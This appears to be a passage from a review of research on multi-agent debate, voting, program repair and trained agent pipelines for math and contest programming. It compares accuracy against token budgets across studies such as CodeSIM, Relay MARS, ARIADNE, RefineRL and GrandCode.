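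Tran and Kiela support their result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Agents compute their messages from the original context, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. An ideal reader with the full context would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages. But real models have limited computation, so the theorem cannot show how best to use a limited number of tokens. The statement of a mathematics or programming problem already determines which answers are correct, and a model fails because it has not worked one out. Another agent's message can help by supplying work that the reader has not done.

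Tran and Kiela also expected groups of agents to do better when a single agent could not make good use of its context. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a group that solved the question in steps beat the single agent.

The value of a longer chain also depends on the model. *The Cost of Consensus* tested a single agent with ten times the usual output allowance and an instruction to try several approaches and check its work. On hard general-knowledge questions, this raised a Qwen model's score from 57.3% to 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. On hard arithmetic problems, the same change lowered a Ministral model's score from 24.7% to 18.7%. All the models stopped before using up their allowance.

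### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Largest models | What was equal | Compared with | Result for debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Jain and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-4 | Cap on calls or on all tokens | Vote | Usually behind |
| Mirzaei | 3 billion parameters for debate | Tokens written | Vote | 2.3 to 5.6 points behind, not significant |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Estimated running time | Vote | 1.3 points ahead |
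| Nguyen and colleagues | 12 billion parameters | Window and number of agents | Vote | Level or behind in 93% of cases |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Tokens written | One long chain | 0.2 to 9.9 points ahead |
| Tran and Kiela | DeepSeek-R1 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cap on thinking tokens | One chain | Usually level or behind |

Much of the conflict comes from different baselines. Debate can beat a single chain and still lose to a vote, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues. Tran and Kiela did not test a vote. In their closest design, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. That judging step hurt Mirzaei's smaller models.

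The two studies that compared debate with a single chain also used different kinds of model. The models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment stopped after a few hundred tokens, while Tran and Kiela's could make better use of a higher token limit. However, a single agent and a group with the same limit may still use different numbers of tokens. In one of Tran and Kiela's analyses, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many thinking tokens alone as in a group, which makes the single agent's results more impressive.

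Budget size may explain some of the difference among the studies that used a vote. Voting levelled off at around ten samples in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments, so a method that kept improving could overtake it on a larger budget. Model size may also matter, because a larger model should be better at recognising a good argument. But it cannot explain all of the difference, since voting also usually won in 2024 with models as large as LLaMA-2-70B.

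### What carries over to programs

The case against Self-Refine without tests remains strong when every generated token is counted. On short Python exercises, it usually made the model's first program worse, so generating several independent programs and choosing one with a reasonable selector should beat Self-Refine by more than the first program alone does.

Voting also works for code when the system groups programs by their outputs. On LiveCodeBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. Two methods of grouping 64 programs raised this to 48.1% and 52.7%. A simpler vote by Launer and colleagues did at least about as well as the better method, without further model calls. These gains are as large as those in mathematics, but they relied on the benchmark's own test inputs, which a contestant would not have.

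The advantage of voting may not extend to the hardest contest problems. Mirzaei's models answered 44% to 90% of questions correctly with one sample, so the right answer was often the most common one. On problems that a model rarely solves, few samples are correct, so a vote is much less likely to select a right answer.

These results may not apply to repair, mainly because repair can use tests, while Mirzaei's critic had only the model's own opinion. The equal-budget evidence for repair with tests is more mixed. Verma found that fresh samples beat repair for small models, while Arimbur found that repair did as well or better for larger ones, although the token counts in Arimbur's study favoured repair.

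Both studies suggest keeping repair chains short. In Verma's experiments, the first two retries produced about half of the total gain, and in Arimbur's, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of it. If those rounds fail, it may be better to use the remaining tokens to write a new program, as the experiments with repair trees also suggested. However, neither study needed a selector, because both stopped when a program passed the scoring tests.

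Larger programming tasks may also benefit from a division of labour that a mathematics problem does not need. *CodeTeam* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a multi-agent system that writes whole software repositories with a single agent given about the same machine time. The team's code passed 48.25% of the tests and the single agent's passed 45.80%. The single agent's extra computation had narrowed the gap, and neither system produced a fully working repository in 520 attempts.

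## What have larger and trained agent systems achieved on contest problems, and at what cost?

Many systems built for programming contests combine planning, coding, testing and debugging in one pipeline. They usually score well above a single attempt but use many times as many tokens. Some have also had extra training, which may have improved the model's single attempts as much as its performance in the pipeline.

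### Separate roles for planning, coding and debugging

MapCoder, which Islam, Ali and Parvez introduced in 2024, is an early example. It divides the work among four agents, each with its own prompt. The first finds related problems, the second plans a solution, the third writes the program and the fourth debugs it.

The same researchers' CodeSIM (2025) adds a check of the plan before the model writes any code. The model traces its plan step by step on the public tests and revises it if it finds a fault. It then writes the program, and the system runs it on the same tests. If the program fails, a debugging agent revises it up to a fixed number of times. If it still fails, the system starts again with a new plan. The system submits the first program that passes, or the last one written if none does.

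Like the repair loops described earlier, CodeSIM would miss the bug in program D from the voting example, because a plan with the same mistake also gives the right answer on the public test.

PairCoder (2024) imitates two people programming together. A Navigator agent proposes plans and directs the work, and a Driver agent writes the code. The Navigator generates five plans at once and groups similar ones, so the system can try different approaches without writing a full program for each plan.

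*Multi-Specialist LLM Relay System for Competitive Programming* (Mikhailov, Burtsev and Sagirova, 2026) describes Relay MARS, which has eleven specialists in subjects such as graphs, geometry and strings. Each specialist reads the problem alongside matching articles from an algorithms reference and reports whether it can help. The system selects up to three. The first writes a program, gets its public test results, and then keeps or repairs it before passing it on. The system rejects any repair that passes fewer public tests than the specialist's own draft. However, the next specialist can replace the whole program, so a correct one can still be lost.

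### The same model on the same problems

Mikhailov and colleagues ran these systems, except MapCoder, on the 165 CodeContests test problems with Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters. PairCoder wrote Python and the others wrote C++. The last column shows each system's token use as a multiple of that for a direct answer in the same language.

| System | Solved | Tokens per problem | Calls | Seconds | Direct answers for the same tokens |
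|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.0% | 1,800 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| One specialist, no tests run | 52.9% | 25,000 | 12 | 60 | 14 |
| Earlier relay, no test feedback | 55.2% | 34,100 | 17.1 | 192 | 19 |
| Relay MARS | 62.4% | 40,300 | 16.6 | 244 | 22 |
| PairCoder (Python) | 70.5% | 27,600 | 7.6 | 427 | 17 |
| CodeSIM | 73.1% | 32,200 | 10.2 | 818 | 18 |

Relay MARS took less than a third of CodeSIM's time, but it made more model calls, used more tokens and solved about 18 fewer problems. Mikhailov and colleagues emphasise that it needed only 2.3 "recorded pipeline stages" per problem, but that figure counts entries in the system's history, not model calls.

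Relay MARS probably uses more than half of its tokens to choose the team, before it writes any code. The single-specialist system makes twelve calls and uses 25,000 tokens. Eleven of those calls only ask the specialists whether the problem suits them, and relay MARS starts with the same eleven. The replies to these questions are short, which suggests that the token totals include the text the model reads. Counting only generated tokens would make relay MARS's token use look lower.

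The specialists' knowledge seems to have added little. A version with general-purpose agents and no reference articles solved 61.5%, less than one percentage point below the full system. Test feedback probably mattered more, since the earlier relay without it solved 55.2%. The two relays also differed in other ways, including a final clean-up of the code, but that step changed the result on only one problem.

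CodeSIM used about as many tokens as 18 direct answers. Mikhailov and colleagues did not test repeated sampling with a selector at that token budget, so the table cannot show whether planning and debugging are a better use of the tokens. Direct answering failed on about 86 problems, and CodeSIM solved 41 more problems than direct answering did. A sampling system would need the same gain to match CodeSIM.

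Sampling could also save tokens by stopping as soon as a program passes the public tests, as CodeSIM does. Because CodeSIM stops early on some problems but can run up to 45 rounds of debugging on hard ones, its token use per problem had a standard deviation of 54,800. If a sampling system needed only one attempt on half of the problems, it could make about 35 attempts on each of the others and still match CodeSIM's average token use.

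The experiment also left out a single long attempt. It capped each reply at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it writes code. PairCoder ended with a cut-off reply on about 11% of problems, and these counted as failures. A direct answer with a limit of 32,000 tokens would have cost no more than CodeSIM and might have done much better than 48%.

Relay MARS also beat a direct answer with two other models, raising Qwen3.5-27B from 19.2% to 29.7% and GPT-5.4-mini from 14.9% to 50.3%. GPT-5.4-mini's gain is hard to interpret because a single specialist that ran no tests already reached 36.4%. Changing the prompt seems to have fixed a basic problem with the model's direct answers, perhaps their format or the amount of reasoning.

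### Searching over plans, programs and repairs

CodeSIM follows one plan at a time, whereas *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree of program drafts and returns to whichever looks most promising. It tests a draft, then tries actions such as choosing a new strategy, writing more tests or repairing the code. A shared record of failed tests and proposed repairs lets it use what it finds on one branch when working on another.

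To choose between drafts, ARIADNE gives each draft u that grew from an earlier draft v the score

$$\bar{X}(u)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N(v)+1)}{N(u)}}$$

$\bar{X}(u)$ is the average reward on that branch, and N counts how often the search has visited a draft. The constant C controls how strongly the search favours drafts it has rarely visited. Suppose C is 1.4 and v has been visited eleven times. A draft with an average reward of 0.6 after ten visits scores about 1.3, and one with a reward of 0.4 after a single visit scores about 2.6. The search will probably explore the second, even though its average reward is lower so far.

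With GPT-4o, ARIADNE solved 46.7% of the CodeContests problems using about 30,400 tokens per problem, and CodeSIM solved 26.1% using about 16,100. ARIADNE used slightly more tokens per solved problem, 65,100 compared with 61,600. Wei and colleagues describe the overall budget as consistent across methods, but ARIADNE used almost twice as many tokens, and CodeSIM might have solved more problems with another 14,000 tokens per problem.

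In a more informative test, they kept the same agents and budget but replaced the tree search with one that always takes the best-looking next step and never goes back. The score fell from 46.7% to 36.4%, a difference of 17 problems. This suggests that being able to abandon a poor approach helps, which fits the earlier finding that several fresh starts beat a long chain of repairs.

The comparison with CodeSIM has two further weaknesses. First, ARIADNE stops when a program passes "all tests under the evaluation protocol". If these include the hidden tests, ARIADNE used information that a contestant wouldn't have. Second, CodeSIM may have been a weak baseline. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, GPT-4o solved 27.6% of the same 165 problems by writing three programs and using the public tests to choose one. That is slightly more than CodeSIM's score and probably took far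 fewer than 16,100 tokens, although the prompts and model versions may have differed.

Wei and colleagues also ran both systems on two recent regional contests with 13 problems each. ARIADNE's first program was correct on 7 of the 26 problems, compared with 3 for CodeSIM. With up to five programs per problem, ARIADNE solved 14 and CodeSIM solved 10.

### Remembering earlier problems

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory, whereas the systems described so far start every problem from scratch. A Planner restates the problem in mathematical terms and picks an approach, a Solver writes the program, an Oracle builds extra tests, and a Hacker looks for inputs that break the program. The Solver repairs its code with small edits and accepts an edit only if every test that passed before still passes.

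Each agent has its own store of notes from past problems, and training adjusts which notes the agent retrieves. To train the Solver's store, the system attempts each problem once with the notes and once without them. If the notes help the program pass more tests, the system becomes more likely to retrieve them for similar problems. The language model's weights stay the same.

Solvita raised GPT-5.4's score on CodeContests from 40.0% in a single pass to 82.4%. It reportedly uses about as many tokens as existing multi-agent systems, which would be many times what a single pass uses. Solvita also draws on a memory built from 8,017 contest problems and official explanations of reference problems, which the single pass did not have. Comparing Solvita with repeated samples that had access to the same memory would separate the value of its four agents from the value of the memory.

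### Training a model to doubt its own program

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained small models to revise programs more effectively. Their loop runs each program on the public tests. If the program fails, the next prompt includes the failed test and the program's output. If it passes, the loop prompts the model to check again for mistakes, slow code and answers copied from the public tests. After four failures in a row, the model starts again from the problem statement. The loop ends after eight passes in a row or 16 programs in total, and submits the last program.

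The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. A simple reward would be 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other, but then a model learns nothing from a problem that it never solves. Fu and colleagues instead used

$$R=\left(\frac{k}{|T|}\right)^2$$

where k is the number of tests that the program passes before its first failure and |T| is the total number of tests. With ten tests, a program that first fails on the sixth earns 0.25, and one that first fails on the ninth earns 0.64.

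The next table separates the effect of the loop from that of training. It shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved in two LiveCodeBench sets.

| Extra training | Set 1, one attempt | Set 1, loop | Set 2, one attempt | Set 2, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Problems only | 67.0 | 72.9 | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| Problems and revisions | 70.4 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 67.8 |

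The loop added about 9 and 7 points on the two sets before training, and about 6 on each after the full training. Training therefore raised the final score mainly by making the model better at solving problems, including on its first attempt, rather than by increasing the gain from the loop. The form of the reward also mattered more than practice at revising. With the same training data but a simple pass-or-fail reward, single-attempt scores were only 64.2% and 55.4%.

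Fu and colleagues then compared the loop with other ways to use up to 16 calls to the fully trained model. The third set contains 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad.

| Strategy | Set 1 | Set 2 | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.4 | 61.6 | 59.8 |
| 16 fresh programs, random choice among those that pass | 74.1 | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Fresh programs until one passes | 74.3 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
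| Revisions until one passes | 74.4 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| Loop that keeps doubting | 76.0 | 67.8 | 64.7 |

The third and fourth rows compare fresh sampling with repair under contest conditions, where both methods use only the public tests and stop at the first program that passes them. Their scores differ by at most half a point, so repair had no clear advantage over fresh sampling, even though this model was trained on revisions.

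Continuing to revise after a program passed its tests did help, with the doubting loop beating fresh sampling by about three, five and seven problems on the three sets. This is better evidence for self-criticism than most of the earlier results, because no failing test guided those later revisions. The trained model rarely broke its own correct programs (0.53% of rounds on the second set).

The limit of 16 calls did not equalize compute. A method that stops at the first program that passes may need only one, while the doubting loop needs at least eight. The loop averaged 8.7 rounds of about 17,600 tokens each, or roughly 150,000 tokens per problem. Before training, rounds averaged about 10,300 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. Fu and colleagues also chose at random among those of the 16 fresh programs that passed. Voting on the programs' outputs would have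 been a stronger baseline.

The small model with the loop came within about five points of a single attempt by Qwen3-235B on both LiveCodeBench sets. Extra computation can therefore partly make up for size, but a model that writes 150,000 tokens does not necessarily use less computation than a larger one that answers once.

### Training different models together

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so a team of different models might find more correct programs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI-MARS²*, tested this idea by training models inside a tree search. At each step the search picks a model, which writes a new program or revises an earlier one. When the tree is complete, training compares every program with the average for the whole tree:

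$$\hat{A}_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The reward $r_k$ is 1 if program k passes every test and 0 otherwise. If two programs out of ten are correct, each correct one gets a value of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Training makes programs with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. Because the whole tree forms one group, each model learns from how each of its programs compares with its other programs and with its partner's.

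On 175 LiveCodeBench problems, with 60 attempts at each, the reported scores are 58.3% after ordinary single-agent training, 59.4% after training one model in several roles and 62.3% after training different models together. These scores appear to compare training methods for the same team, Qwen3-8B and AReaL-8B, rather than a single agent, a team of copies and a mixed team. Without any of this training, the pair scored 57.1%.

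The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to train a team than about which models to put in it. Training the two models together beat ordinary training by seven problems. It also made the models better on their own. Qwen3-8B's single-attempt score rose by 8.0 points, 4.4 more than with ordinary training, so part of the team's gain must come from having better members.

Mixing models did not reliably help before training, and some mixed teams of 14-billion-parameter models did worse than teams of copies of one model. Even after training, the advantage could be small. Qwen3-14B and AReaL-14B, trained together, wrote at least one correct program for 81.7% of problems. AReaL-14B alone, trained in several roles, did so for 81.1%, one problem fewer. Adding a third model to the trained pair lowered the figure to 80.0%.

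The team also lost problems by choosing the wrong program. The 8-billion-parameter pair that scored 62.3% wrote at least one correct program on 75.4% of the problems. It failed about 23 problems because it chose an incorrect program when it had also written a correct one, and about 43 because it never wrote a correct one. Wang and colleagues had trained a separate scoring model to choose among programs that passed the public tests, but for this pair, using that model solved only one more problem than taking the last program that passed.

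They also changed the search to give more detailed error messages and encourage longer chains of revision. In one group of 14-billion-parameter models, the share of programs at least four levels deep rose from about 6% to 20%. Across five combinations of team and training, the changes raised scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points, or one to three problems.

The best team, two 32-billion-parameter models, reached 77.7% and beat GPT-5.1's reported score. That result combines extra training with a search over many programs, so it is not evidence that two models working together are better than one on the same model budget.

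### Live judges and live contests

During a real contest, a system can also learn from its submissions. A-ProS, another system from 2026, submits its programs to a live judge, which runs them on hidden tests. The verdict may be only "wrong answer" or "too slow", but that is enough to rule out a program that passed every public test. CodeSIM and the RefineRL loop do not get this information before they submit, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of A-ProS.

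Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, measured how much these verdicts can add. Their system writes its own tests and submits a program only if it passes them. On 50 Codeforces problems, programs that passed a basic set of generated tests were correct on 42. Adding inputs on which candidate programs gave different outputs, and inputs designed to break a particular program, raised the total to 48. Feedback from rejected submissions helped the system solve the last two.

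GrandCode also analyzes a problem before writing a full solution. A smaller model proposes a property of the answer, such as a formula, and the system checks it against a slow but reliable program on small inputs. If the check fails, the model uses the counterexample to revise its proposal. Only proposals that pass go to the main solver, which is based on the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5.

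On the hardest problems, the system goes further and trains the solver during the contest. It ranks the programs written so far by reward and gives the program in position j the weight

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-\lambda j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}e^{-\lambda m}}$$

With four programs and λ = 0, each has a weight of 25%. At λ = 1, the best program has 64% and the worst 3%. The system raises λ as training proceeds because the goal is one excellent program, not a good average. This training changes the model's parameters, so GrandCode is not purely a test-time method.

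The researchers measured progress at each stage on 100 problems, including 20 at the highest level of difficulty.

| Stage | Solved, all 100 | Solved, hardest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.5 | 64 | 4 |
| After training on problems and worked solutions | 73 | 7 |
| With a model that summarises long reasoning | 72 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning with all the components | 81 | 13 |
| With training during the problem | 85 | 15 |

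Most of the 21 extra problems solved came from training before the test. Learning while working on a problem added four, including two of the hardest. The table does not separate the effect of the checked proposals from that of other changes made during reinforcement learning, so the proposals' contribution is unclear. For comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73 and GPT-5.4 solved 72.

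GrandCode then took first place in three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026, ahead of every human participant, and was the first to finish all the problems in each. Two of the rounds were in Division 2, which is mainly for lower-rated contestants, and the third combined both divisions. The team submitted individual solutions as they were ready, then a full set from one account. Penalties for earlier wrong submissions did not count against that account. Li and colleagues expect the effect of these penalties to be small, since no problem needed more than four submissions.

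These results show that a trained system can beat strong human programmers within a contest's time limit. But contests do not limit computation, so placing first does not show whether GrandCode's division of labour was more efficient than giving its trained solver the same resources to write and test independent programs.
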